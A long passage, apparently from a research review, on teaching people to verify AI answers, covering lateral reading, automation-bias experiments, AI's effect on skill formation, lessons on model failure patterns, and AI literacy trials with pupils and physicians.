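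The trial in the librarian's answer had a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned whole groups of students in six high schools to the new lessons or the usual ones. Their own summary, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, reports that students in classrooms with the new lessons got significantly better at judging credibility.

Fendt and colleagues' average of 0.42 and range of −0.33 to 1.17 cover all four approaches they compared. The average therefore probably understates the effect of lateral reading, and the range doesn't show how much results vary among lateral reading lessons alone. Lessons also worked better when students practised on the open internet.

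It is less clear whether the lessons help students tell reliable sites from unreliable ones or only make them more suspicious. Andrews describes the Stanford test as a test of spotting dubious websites. If a test contains only dubious sites, a student who distrusts everything can do well on it. The fact-checkers passed a harder test, because they also had to recognise that the Academy was what it claimed to be.

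### From websites to chatbots

Lateral reading works quickly on websites because one organisation is usually responsible for a whole site. After one search about the American College of Pediatricians, a reader knows how to treat everything it publishes. A chatbot's answer can combine claims from many places, and the reader can't tell whether a particular sentence is true from knowing which company built the chatbot. She has to investigate the important claims and their sources one by one, which takes longer.

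Researchers writing in Education Week have adapted the approach for teachers. They advise having students ask the chatbot to cite its sources, then examine those sources and ask at least one follow-up question. For a disputed question, such as whether raising the minimum wage eliminates jobs, students can ask for a table of arguments on both sides with links, as the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends. The lessons in Brodsky and colleagues' first trial were based on Caulfield's materials.

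They also suggest having several students ask the same question word for word. At a university workshop, students asked ChatGPT whether Daniel Waldo, who lived to 101, had voted for both George Washington and Abraham Lincoln. Some got a yes and others a no. A follow-up question settled it. Waldo can't have voted for Washington because he lived in Connecticut, where only the state's electors voted in the first two presidential elections.

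In a pilot by the same researchers, 117 high-school students read a chatbot's detailed answer about the history of a Black neighbourhood in Sacramento. The answer was false and had no links. About three in ten students trusted it, about two in ten didn't, and nearly half weren't sure. The students had internet access, and 17 said they would follow up, but none did.

This was a pilot, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But the students who weren't sure were right to doubt the answer, and their doubt didn't lead them to check it. A lesson that only made students more doubtful might have left more of them unsure without getting them to check.

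Teachers already have lessons that combine the two subjects. In Common Sense Media's *How to SIFT with AI*, students use Caulfield's SIFT method (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims to their origin) on an article written by AI. They may use AI to help with the checking, but they learn not to trust its output without verifying it. But the trials of lateral reading tested people on websites, so they can't show that such lessons improve judgement of AI answers.

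### What experienced users describe

In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews with people who had registered for its courses on using AI. Of the 129 who started an interview, 94 finished it. They described recent work with Claude and how they had checked it, and 51% mentioned comparing the output with something external, such as a source document, their own data, a test or another person.

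Anthropic also counted a second AI as external, and ten accounts described using one. Some of the 51% may therefore have checked one model's answer only against another's, which can miss errors the two models share.

Among the 62 people who named an obstacle to checking answers, lack of subject knowledge came up most often. The interviewers had expected time pressure to be the main one. Some people without technical training had let Claude lead them through software projects and couldn't tell whether its design decisions were good. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice.

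In a survey at the end, participants rated their confidence out of 5. They were most confident about knowing when to verify an answer (3.9), less confident about judging whether it was correct (3.7), and least confident about judging whether it was complete (3.5). These differences are small, but they are consistent with the interviews.

People also gave 18 accounts of missed errors, and half of those who gave them had changed how they worked as a result. Some now had Claude quote its source before making a recommendation, and others approved each stage of a long task instead of reviewing everything at the end.

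These people had all chosen to take a course and then volunteered for an unpaid interview. About two-thirds of those surveyed used AI every day, and about two-thirds had at least six months' experience. They probably check more than most users do, and Anthropic makes no claim about how common any habit is outside this group. The company was also studying its own customers. It used a Claude-based interviewer and a language model to sort the replies, although people reviewed part of the sorting. Nobody observed the checks or measured whether they caught errors.

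### Checking without knowing the subject

Wineburg told Stanford News that scepticism may be more useful than knowledge for judging information online. The people Anthropic interviewed thought they lacked knowledge. Both can be right, because they were describing different judgements. The fact-checkers didn't need to know anything about paediatrics to find out who ran a website, but someone deciding whether a garden plan suits her soil needs to know something about gardening.

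| Check | What someone new to the subject can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Find the cited passage and compare it with the claim | Whether specialists consider the source outdated or weak |
| Arithmetic | Recalculate a total or a percentage | Whether it was the right calculation |
| Tests | Run a program or try a formula on a simple case | Which unusual cases it ought to handle |
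| Completeness | Compare the answer with an expert's checklist | Anything the checklist also leaves out |
| Method or design | Ask someone who knows the subject | Most problems, if she has nobody to ask |

The librarian could open both links and multiply six by 50 without any training in research. She could also see that students had lost half the points, because Andrews reports this right after the doubling. But she had to know why an experiment needs a comparison group before she could ask how much students in ordinary classes improved. If the chatbot had recommended a flawed way to test her own students, she might not have noticed, and opening the links wouldn't have helped.

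Subject knowledge also helps people find ordinary factual errors. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which people who knew more about cars were better at spotting errors in Wikipedia. But Education Week (2023) notes that award-winning academics are also fooled when they judge websites outside their own subject.

Anthropic suggests keeping a list of people to ask about unfamiliar subjects. Asking them is probably the best substitute for expertise when an answer depends on method or design. For routine questions, checking official guidance is quicker. A traveller who doesn't know that airlines limit the weight of bags as well as their size will find both limits on the airline's baggage page.

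### How using AI can hold back the knowledge that checking requires

People learn a subject partly by doing the work themselves, so handing the work to AI may leave them less able to judge the result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

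The engineers who had the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it. Shen and Tamkin report this difference as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%, which a reader can check without knowing any programming. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations. With 52 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size isn't. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

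Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions that reflect what someone needs to know to supervise AI-written code. Debugging questions tested whether people could find an error and explain it. Code-reading questions tested whether they understood what a program did. Conceptual questions tested whether they knew how to use the library properly. An engineer without this conceptual knowledge may see that a program runs but miss that its design is poor.

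The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Engineers without the assistant ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to find errors. The breakdown by question type wasn't preregistered, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Scores also depended on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
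|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% |

The people with the lowest scores had relied on the assistant for checking. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were already struggling may have asked for more help with errors. But the results at least suggest that people don't learn to check their work by having a model do it.

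The experiment didn't test whether engineers could catch mistakes in AI-written code, so the link between lower quiz scores and worse checking is only a reasonable inference. The quiz also came straight after the task, and Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible. An engineer who already knew Trio might have lost nothing by using the assistant.

Other research points the same way, with similar reservations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. They chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect who needed help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for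 two elite competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments have repeatedly found people's unaided ability to be flat or lower after AI assistance, depending on how they used it. It adds that no one has yet shown AI to be eroding learning on a large scale.

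## Teaching where models go wrong, and practising on their errors

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the engineers who worked without an AI assistant ran into more errors, and probably learned to find errors by fixing them. People might learn to check AI answers in a similar way if a course exposed them to an AI's mistakes. A teacher could also just warn them that mistakes happen, or describe the kinds of question a system often gets wrong.

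Describing a model's failures teaches learners where its answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a warning teaches them only that errors are possible. Practising on those errors may change how closely learners check answers, even if they already knew that the system could fail.

### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka tested warnings in a second flight experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations, but this time the students' instructions about checking differed:

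| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's recommendations | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, plus an explanation of automation bias, the errors it causes and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Students who heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instructions. But no instruction measurably reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Displaying the word "Verify" with each recommendation had no effect on either kind of error, nor did adding a second crew member. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

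A student can check a recommendation that appears on the screen. If the aid shows nothing, she has to remember to keep looking at the gauges, and a talk beforehand is probably less likely to get her to do that.

The evidence is weaker that the explanation added anything to a firm order to check. Skitka reports that the group given the explanation did significantly better than both other groups. If she divided the crews evenly, each group had 32, and the published averages and standard deviations put the explanation group 1.25 errors below the ordinary group, with a standard error of about 0.42. But it was only 0.72 below the group that had to check, with a standard error of about 0.48, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. She also doesn't report how often students in each group overrode correct recommendations, so the explanation may have worked partly by making them more suspicious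 of the recommendations in general.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with that, because training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Even the students who had been taught about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

### Meeting the errors in practice

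*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) compared a warning alone with a warning followed by practice. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

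The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout the training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

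| | Warned only | Warned, and met missing alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute before a fault | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The analysis covered only 23 people, so these percentages are rough, but the difference on the first missing alarm is too large to put down to chance. On the second, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others learned in training, though in a spacecraft that first failure could have serious consequences.

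Practice with missing alarms didn't make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues also describe, trainees practised on wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

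People in both experiments evidently learned to distrust a particular function of the aid rather than the aid as a whole. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that trainees experience failures of every function. If the same holds for chatbots, students who have practised on invented citations may start opening sources but still overlook a missing weight limit.

The experiment also helps show whether people follow wrong advice because they don't look at the contrary evidence or because they look and discount it, which Skitka's first study left open. Of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, about 80% hadn't looked at everything they needed to disprove it, and the rest had. On the nine faults before the first failure, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up an average of 89% of the relevant information, compared with 49% for those who later accepted it.

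Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people come to follow wrong advice. People may check it incompletely, see contrary evidence but discount it, or look at that evidence without taking it in. The share of people who follow wrong advice varies widely between experiments on similar tasks. Manzey and colleagues cite one in which 21% followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about three-quarters of Bahner's students.

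### Describing where a model fails

Bahner's students spent two four-hour sessions in the laboratory. It would be quicker to find out in advance where a model tends to fail and tell people. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, break this method into four stages:

1. Give the model a large set of questions with known answers, and sort its answers into right and wrong.
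2. Find groups of similar questions on which the model errs often, and describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
3. Turn the descriptions into advice, such as not using the model for linear equations, and have people practise applying it.
4. Test whether people have become better at deciding when to use the model.

A group is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and the model is often wrong within it. The researchers measure these two properties separately:

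coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a chatbot answers 200 travel questions and gets 20 of them wrong:

| Group of questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about air travel | 18 | 102 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Airline rules that changed in the past year | 9 | 6 | 45% | 1.5 |
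| Ferry times on one small island | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1.0 |

A traveller who doubted every answer about air travel would doubt 102 right answers to catch 18 wrong ones. The ferry group is too small to be worth remembering. Recent rule changes are the best group to teach, because they include nearly half the errors and few right answers. Stringham and colleagues treat a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of its answers in that group wrong.

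### Why earlier attempts fell short

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues carried out all four stages. Their lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with the help of a vision model, but not when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors formed patterns. When Stringham and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by subject, the model reached the 0.5 cutoff in all five mathematics subjects and in two of the health subjects. Those two accounted for 36.7% of its errors in the health category.

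The descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic methods on groups whose correct descriptions were already known, and a language model scored how well each new description matched, from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed closely with a person's. The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 in its basic form, depending on the model and the questions. A simpler method, showing GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5. A description that scores 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, but one that scores 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. Mozannar's participants may therefore have studied poor descriptions.

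Mozannar and colleagues may also have missed some of the benefit because they measured success by how often people ended up with the right answer. Stringham and colleagues propose measuring instead whether people can predict when the model will be wrong. They tested this on 20 people, using Mozannar's questions and descriptions with a few additions. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

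Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations, but the lowest score after the lesson was only 25%. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more than those with one.

### Why better predictions may not give better answers

Someone can correctly predict that a model will make an error and still not know the right answer. Suppose a model gets a third of the four-option questions in some subject wrong. A person who knows nothing about the subject will be right 67% of the time if she follows the model and 25% of the time if she guesses. If she learns that the model is weak in this subject and stops using it there, she will score much lower even though she understands the model better.

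Her answers will improve only if she has something better than the model to rely on. "Check these answers" is therefore safer advice than "don't use the model for these questions", at least when a check is available. Knowing a failure pattern gives her a better estimate of p in the rule for when a check is worthwhile, but it does not raise d, the chance that her check will find the error.

Stringham and colleagues didn't have people answer the questions, so the contrast between better predictions and unchanged accuracy comes from two studies with different participants. They also had no group that judged the questions twice without a lesson in between, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from judging them a second time. Their participants were doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends, recruited after a pilot in which only two of six paid online workers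 seemed to understand the task.

The lesson also made some predictions worse. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Most subjects had only one or two questions, so the exact figures mean little. Stringham and colleagues found that people had matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply, which is easy to do with a short verbal rule. A learner needs a description of a group of questions and practice in recognising which questions belong to it.

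### Playing the part of a model

A teacher can explain how a model works instead of listing its failures, in the hope that learners will work out for themselves when to doubt it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial that takes about 15 minutes. Players act as a language model in training. They predict the next piece of a text, imitate example answers, and choose between two acceptable replies according to a score that represents human preferences. A running display shows whether each choice has made them a better model. Some examples involve stereotypes or persuasion techniques.

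The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either LLMimic or an 11-minute video about the history of AI. On a questionnaire scored out of 70, the LLMimic group rated their own AI literacy at 55.22 on average, compared with 51.44 in the video group. The difference was nearly 0.6 standard deviations, but people who have just finished a tutorial on how AI works may feel better informed without judging its answers any better.

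Everyone then chatted with one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to a children's charity, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and labelled some of them "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the LLMimic group, with a 95% interval from 4% to 65%. In the video group, 32.4% of people paid the agent with no cause. Cutting those odds by 42% would bring the share to about 22%. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

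People's literacy scores didn't predict whether the agents persuaded them, so the rise in self-rated literacy can't explain the effect. Many broad AI literacy courses rely on self-rated scores, but a trial that reports only those scores could miss a change in behaviour or imply one that didn't happen.

Persuasion also fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues concede that LLMimic may build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, much as teaching people to be suspicious might. They see signs of discernment because the LLMimic group rated the hotel agent as more truthful and socially responsible than the video group did. But the scenarios had no right and wrong answers for people to tell apart, so the trial can't show whether discrimination improved. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect lasted beyond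 the session.

### Confidence and feedback

A learner can also practise calibration by saying how sure she is of each answer before she finds out whether it is right. If she was 90% sure of each of 100 answers and only 70 were right, she learns that she was too confident. But she could correct this by saying "70%" every time, which would make her well calibrated on average without helping her tell which answers were wrong. A trial of calibration training therefore also has to measure discrimination, which is whether learners are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

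Long explanations can make both problems harder to solve. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These experiments come closer to testing the fluency explanation directly than most of the evidence for it, although they concern length and confidence rather than whether people accepted the answers.

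In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and the shift lasted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers did become better at discrimination when they had feedback, but they were also paid for right answers.

Calibration training shouldn't aim only to lower confidence in the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* reports that people who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. They need feedback on their own answers as well as the AI's. Koch cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence in themselves relied on AI more sensibly and got better joint results.

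### When the model changes

A list of failures goes out of date when people switch to another model. Stringham and colleagues also tested models on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills and concepts. The number of skills that reached the 0.5 cutoff varied widely:

| Model | Skills worth teaching as weak |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 |
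| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 |

At most one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's five weak skills still met the cutoff for weakness in GPT-4o. Someone who had memorised all five and kept rejecting answers on the other four would under-rely on the new model. She might also assume that GPT-4o was safe on any skill missing from her list. Even an up-to-date list would have missed most of its errors, because GPT-4o's one weak skill accounted for only 11.2% of them.

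These counts exclude one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, though a warning about that skill would have been the most useful one for learners. All five models are also old, and a current model may have no school mathematics skill that reaches the cutoff. A teacher could lower the cutoff to cover more of the current model's errors, but learners would then also have to doubt more right answers.

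Practice on errors may go out of date too. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures had a stronger effect on people than a run of correct advice. That effect helps during a course, but it could also keep people wary of a weakness that a newer model no longer has. None of these experiments trained people on one model and tested them on another, so we don't know how much an outdated lesson would impair people's judgement.

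Lessons about the cause of an error should stay useful longer than lists of subjects that models handle badly. Any model that answers from its training text alone can miss a rule that changed after the text was collected, and any prompt can contain a mistaken idea. But a model that searches the web may find the new rule, and then the user needs to know whether it opened the right page. Learning to open a source or recalculate a total should stay useful longest, because neither check depends on which model wrote the answer.

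People can also test a new model themselves. The traveller could look up the answers to ten questions about baggage rules on the airlines' websites, then ask the model those questions. If the model gets a third of such questions wrong, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one error. Ten right answers wouldn't rule out an occasional mistake, though.

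## What AI literacy courses have changed

Most of the AI literacy courses that researchers have tested combine explanations of how models work, warnings about their mistakes, and advice on both prompting and checking answers. If such a course improves judgement, people who take it should accept fewer wrong answers afterwards without rejecting more right ones.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian pupils a text that took about four minutes to read. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20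 hours of training. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained physicians.

Two other studies asked people about their knowledge, views and intentions but didn't test their judgement. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (2025), Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. *Providing AI training leads to more critical and ethical use*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), describes a course for the university's students.

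| Study | What the course taught, and its length | Learners | Comparison | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, its limits, prompting and checking; 4.3 minutes | 36 pupils aged 18–19 | Random groups; the others read a general introduction | 48.7% with the lesson, 55.9% without; no clear difference | 36.8% with the lesson, 19.1% without |
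| Clerc and colleagues | How chatbots work and fail, prompting, judging replies; 2 hours | 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 | Other classes, without the workshop | No direct measure | No direct measure |
| Qazi and colleagues | What models can do, prompting, critical evaluation; 20 hours | 44 physicians | All trained; random groups saw flawed or error-free advice | No rate; scores 14.0 points lower with flawed advice | No rate |
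| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | AI, with specific training on language models | 58 physicians | All trained; random groups worked with or without a model | No rate | No rate; scores 11.5 points below the model alone |
| Ayre and colleagues | When to ask ChatGPT about health; a brief animation or images | 592 adults without university education | Random groups, including a control group | No measure | No measure |
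| UOC | How AI tools work, with examples and a debate | 929 students | Students from the previous semester | No measure | No measure |

Only Puppart and Aru report both over-reliance and under-reliance, and their trial was the smallest.

### A lesson that made pupils reject more answers

Puppart and Aru tested GPT-4o on mathematics puzzles and chose four that it had solved and four on which it had made a plausible mistake. Pupils saw each puzzle with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and decided whether to use that answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options.

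All the pupils read a short introduction to what ChatGPT can do. The 19 in the lesson group then read about how it predicts the next word, how to write a clear prompt, and what kinds of mistake it makes, including an answer that described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The text also advised pupils to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere.

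The published averages give these values for discrimination (d′) and readiness to accept (c):

| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Correct verdicts | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Pupils who read the lesson were less willing to accept answers in general, as they would be if it had taught them to be suspicious. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but with so few pupils that difference is well within chance. They judged fewer answers correctly even though half the answers were wrong, which favours suspicious readers.

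Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because such an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance was 7 points lower in the lesson group, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A trial would need roughly 260 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point fall. The rise in under-reliance is statistically clearer, but its size is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points.

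The two groups may also have differed in patience. Puppart and Aru dropped five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, which probably left the more careful readers in the lesson group. If so, the lesson should have looked more effective than it was.

The lesson may not have helped because it didn't teach pupils how to tell the four good answers from the four bad ones. It warned pupils that ChatGPT can get even simple mathematics and logic wrong, which was a reason to doubt all eight. Looking up facts wouldn't have helped much with a puzzle about clocks or hugs either.

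Reading ChatGPT's reasoning closely would have helped. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT concluded that one object weighed minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. The lesson had recommended looking for flaws in the reasoning, but pupils who had read the lesson took no longer to decide than those who hadn't.

Taking longer might not have been enough for pupils to judge the answers well. Pupils who spent more time on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent more time on the right answers rejected more of them. Rejecting a wrong answer also didn't mean a pupil could solve the puzzle. After rejecting one, pupils chose the right option in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

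A similar lesson had the opposite effect in an earlier trial by Morrill and Noetel (2023), which Puppart and Aru cite. A five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. The two studies used different participants and materials, and 36 Estonian pupils are too few to show that short texts don't work. In another experiment, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong advice with a reflection step and 62.4% without one.

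### A workshop on prompts and replies

The French workshop gave pupils far more practice. As a class, they discussed common problems in chatbot replies. Small groups then received a goal and a starting prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory reply, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper so that pupils couldn't paste them into the chat. Each came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the suggested prompts left out information the model needed, but the pupils didn't know this.

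| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for the final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils asked far more follow-up questions than the other group, and asking them seems to have helped. Among workshop pupils who had accepted poor prompts, those who asked follow-up questions had final answers that scored about 5 points higher. Clerc and colleagues found no such benefit in the other group, so the workshop may have taught pupils to ask better questions as well as more of them. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't record the wording of the questions.

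Judging a prompt mostly tests whether a pupil can see what it leaves out. Accepting a poor one isn't over-reliance, because she hasn't seen an answer yet. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′ for how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that chance could explain. Pupils' general readiness to accept prompts didn't differ clearly either.

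Clerc and colleagues therefore suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. One result fits this explanation. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points lower on problems where they replaced a complete prompt with their own than on problems where they kept it, probably because they left out something the model needed. Workshop pupils scored no lower when they wrote their own prompts.

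The closest measure of how well pupils judged answers was whether they thought the chatbot's reply was correct. Both groups were more likely to think so when the prompt had been complete, and this difference was larger among workshop pupils. But Clerc and colleagues didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the reply. They had confirmed that incomplete prompts produced poor replies from several models.

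A reply to an incomplete prompt was likely to be too general or to leave something out. Recognising these faults is part of evaluation, but it is a different skill from noticing a false claim, such as the traveller's outdated bag limit, in a complete reply. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking facts against outside sources from both the workshop and the test.

The comparison between groups has weaknesses too. The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and the study had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. If the workshop classes were already stronger, they would have scored higher even without the workshop. The statistical tests allowed for each pupil answering several questions but not for pupils sharing a class, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

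Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. Clerc and colleagues also counted follow-up questions and judgements of replies only for prompts that pupils had accepted. The workshop changed which prompts pupils accepted, so these comparisons don't cover quite the same situations in the two groups.

Even so, it is encouraging that follow-up questions doubled after two hours of teaching. The study can't show how long the habit lasts or whether it would carry over to homework, where pupils write their own prompts.

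### Prompting and evaluation taught together

Because the workshop taught both prompting and evaluation, its results don't show which part helped. The Estonian text and the 20-hour course for physicians also combined the two. A pupil who has learned what a good prompt contains may find it easier to see why a reply is incomplete, so the prompting exercises could have improved evaluation. But those exercises could also have taken time from practice in judging answers, which might have helped more.

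None of the trials in the table directly compared teaching prompting with teaching evaluation. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to a lesson in prompting or an equally long lesson in evaluation, then test both groups on the same right and wrong AI answers. The trial by Koyuturk et al. came closest, but both of its courses taught prompting, and neither measurably improved people's final decisions.

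### Trained physicians and planted errors

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered the capabilities of language models, prompting and critical evaluation. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

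The group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still do considerable harm, compared with right advice, after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the course reduced that harm, because everyone in the trial had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

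The 14-point difference doesn't measure over-reliance directly, though. The comparison group had correct advice on every case. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored the advice still had to diagnose the patient without help, so she could score lower than a colleague who had correct advice.

The companion trial gives a rough estimate of how much that help raised scores. Trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If the planted errors had simply removed this benefit from three of the six cases, the average score would have fallen by about 14 points, the loss that Qazi and colleagues observed.

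This match may be a coincidence, because the two trials compared different groups of physicians and average scores were higher in the trial with planted errors. But it shows that the loss could have occurred even if the errors made no one's diagnosis worse than it would have been without ChatGPT. A third group working without ChatGPT would have helped separate the harm of following wrong advice from the effect of missing good advice.

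The physicians in the companion trial may also have relied on the model too little. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Some of that gap may come from physicians writing less thorough answers, since the score covered supporting and opposing evidence as well as the diagnosis, but presumably they also didn't use some good advice.

According to the companion trial's summary, AI education is critical for good collaboration between physicians and AI. That may be right, but all the physicians in this trial were also trained, so it shows the benefit of having the model, not of the training.

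*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case with a chatbot. Afterwards, they didn't reliably tell when the chatbot had helped them and when it had misled them. A later trial with 72 trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge, rather than more teaching, to get them to scrutinise the AI's advice.

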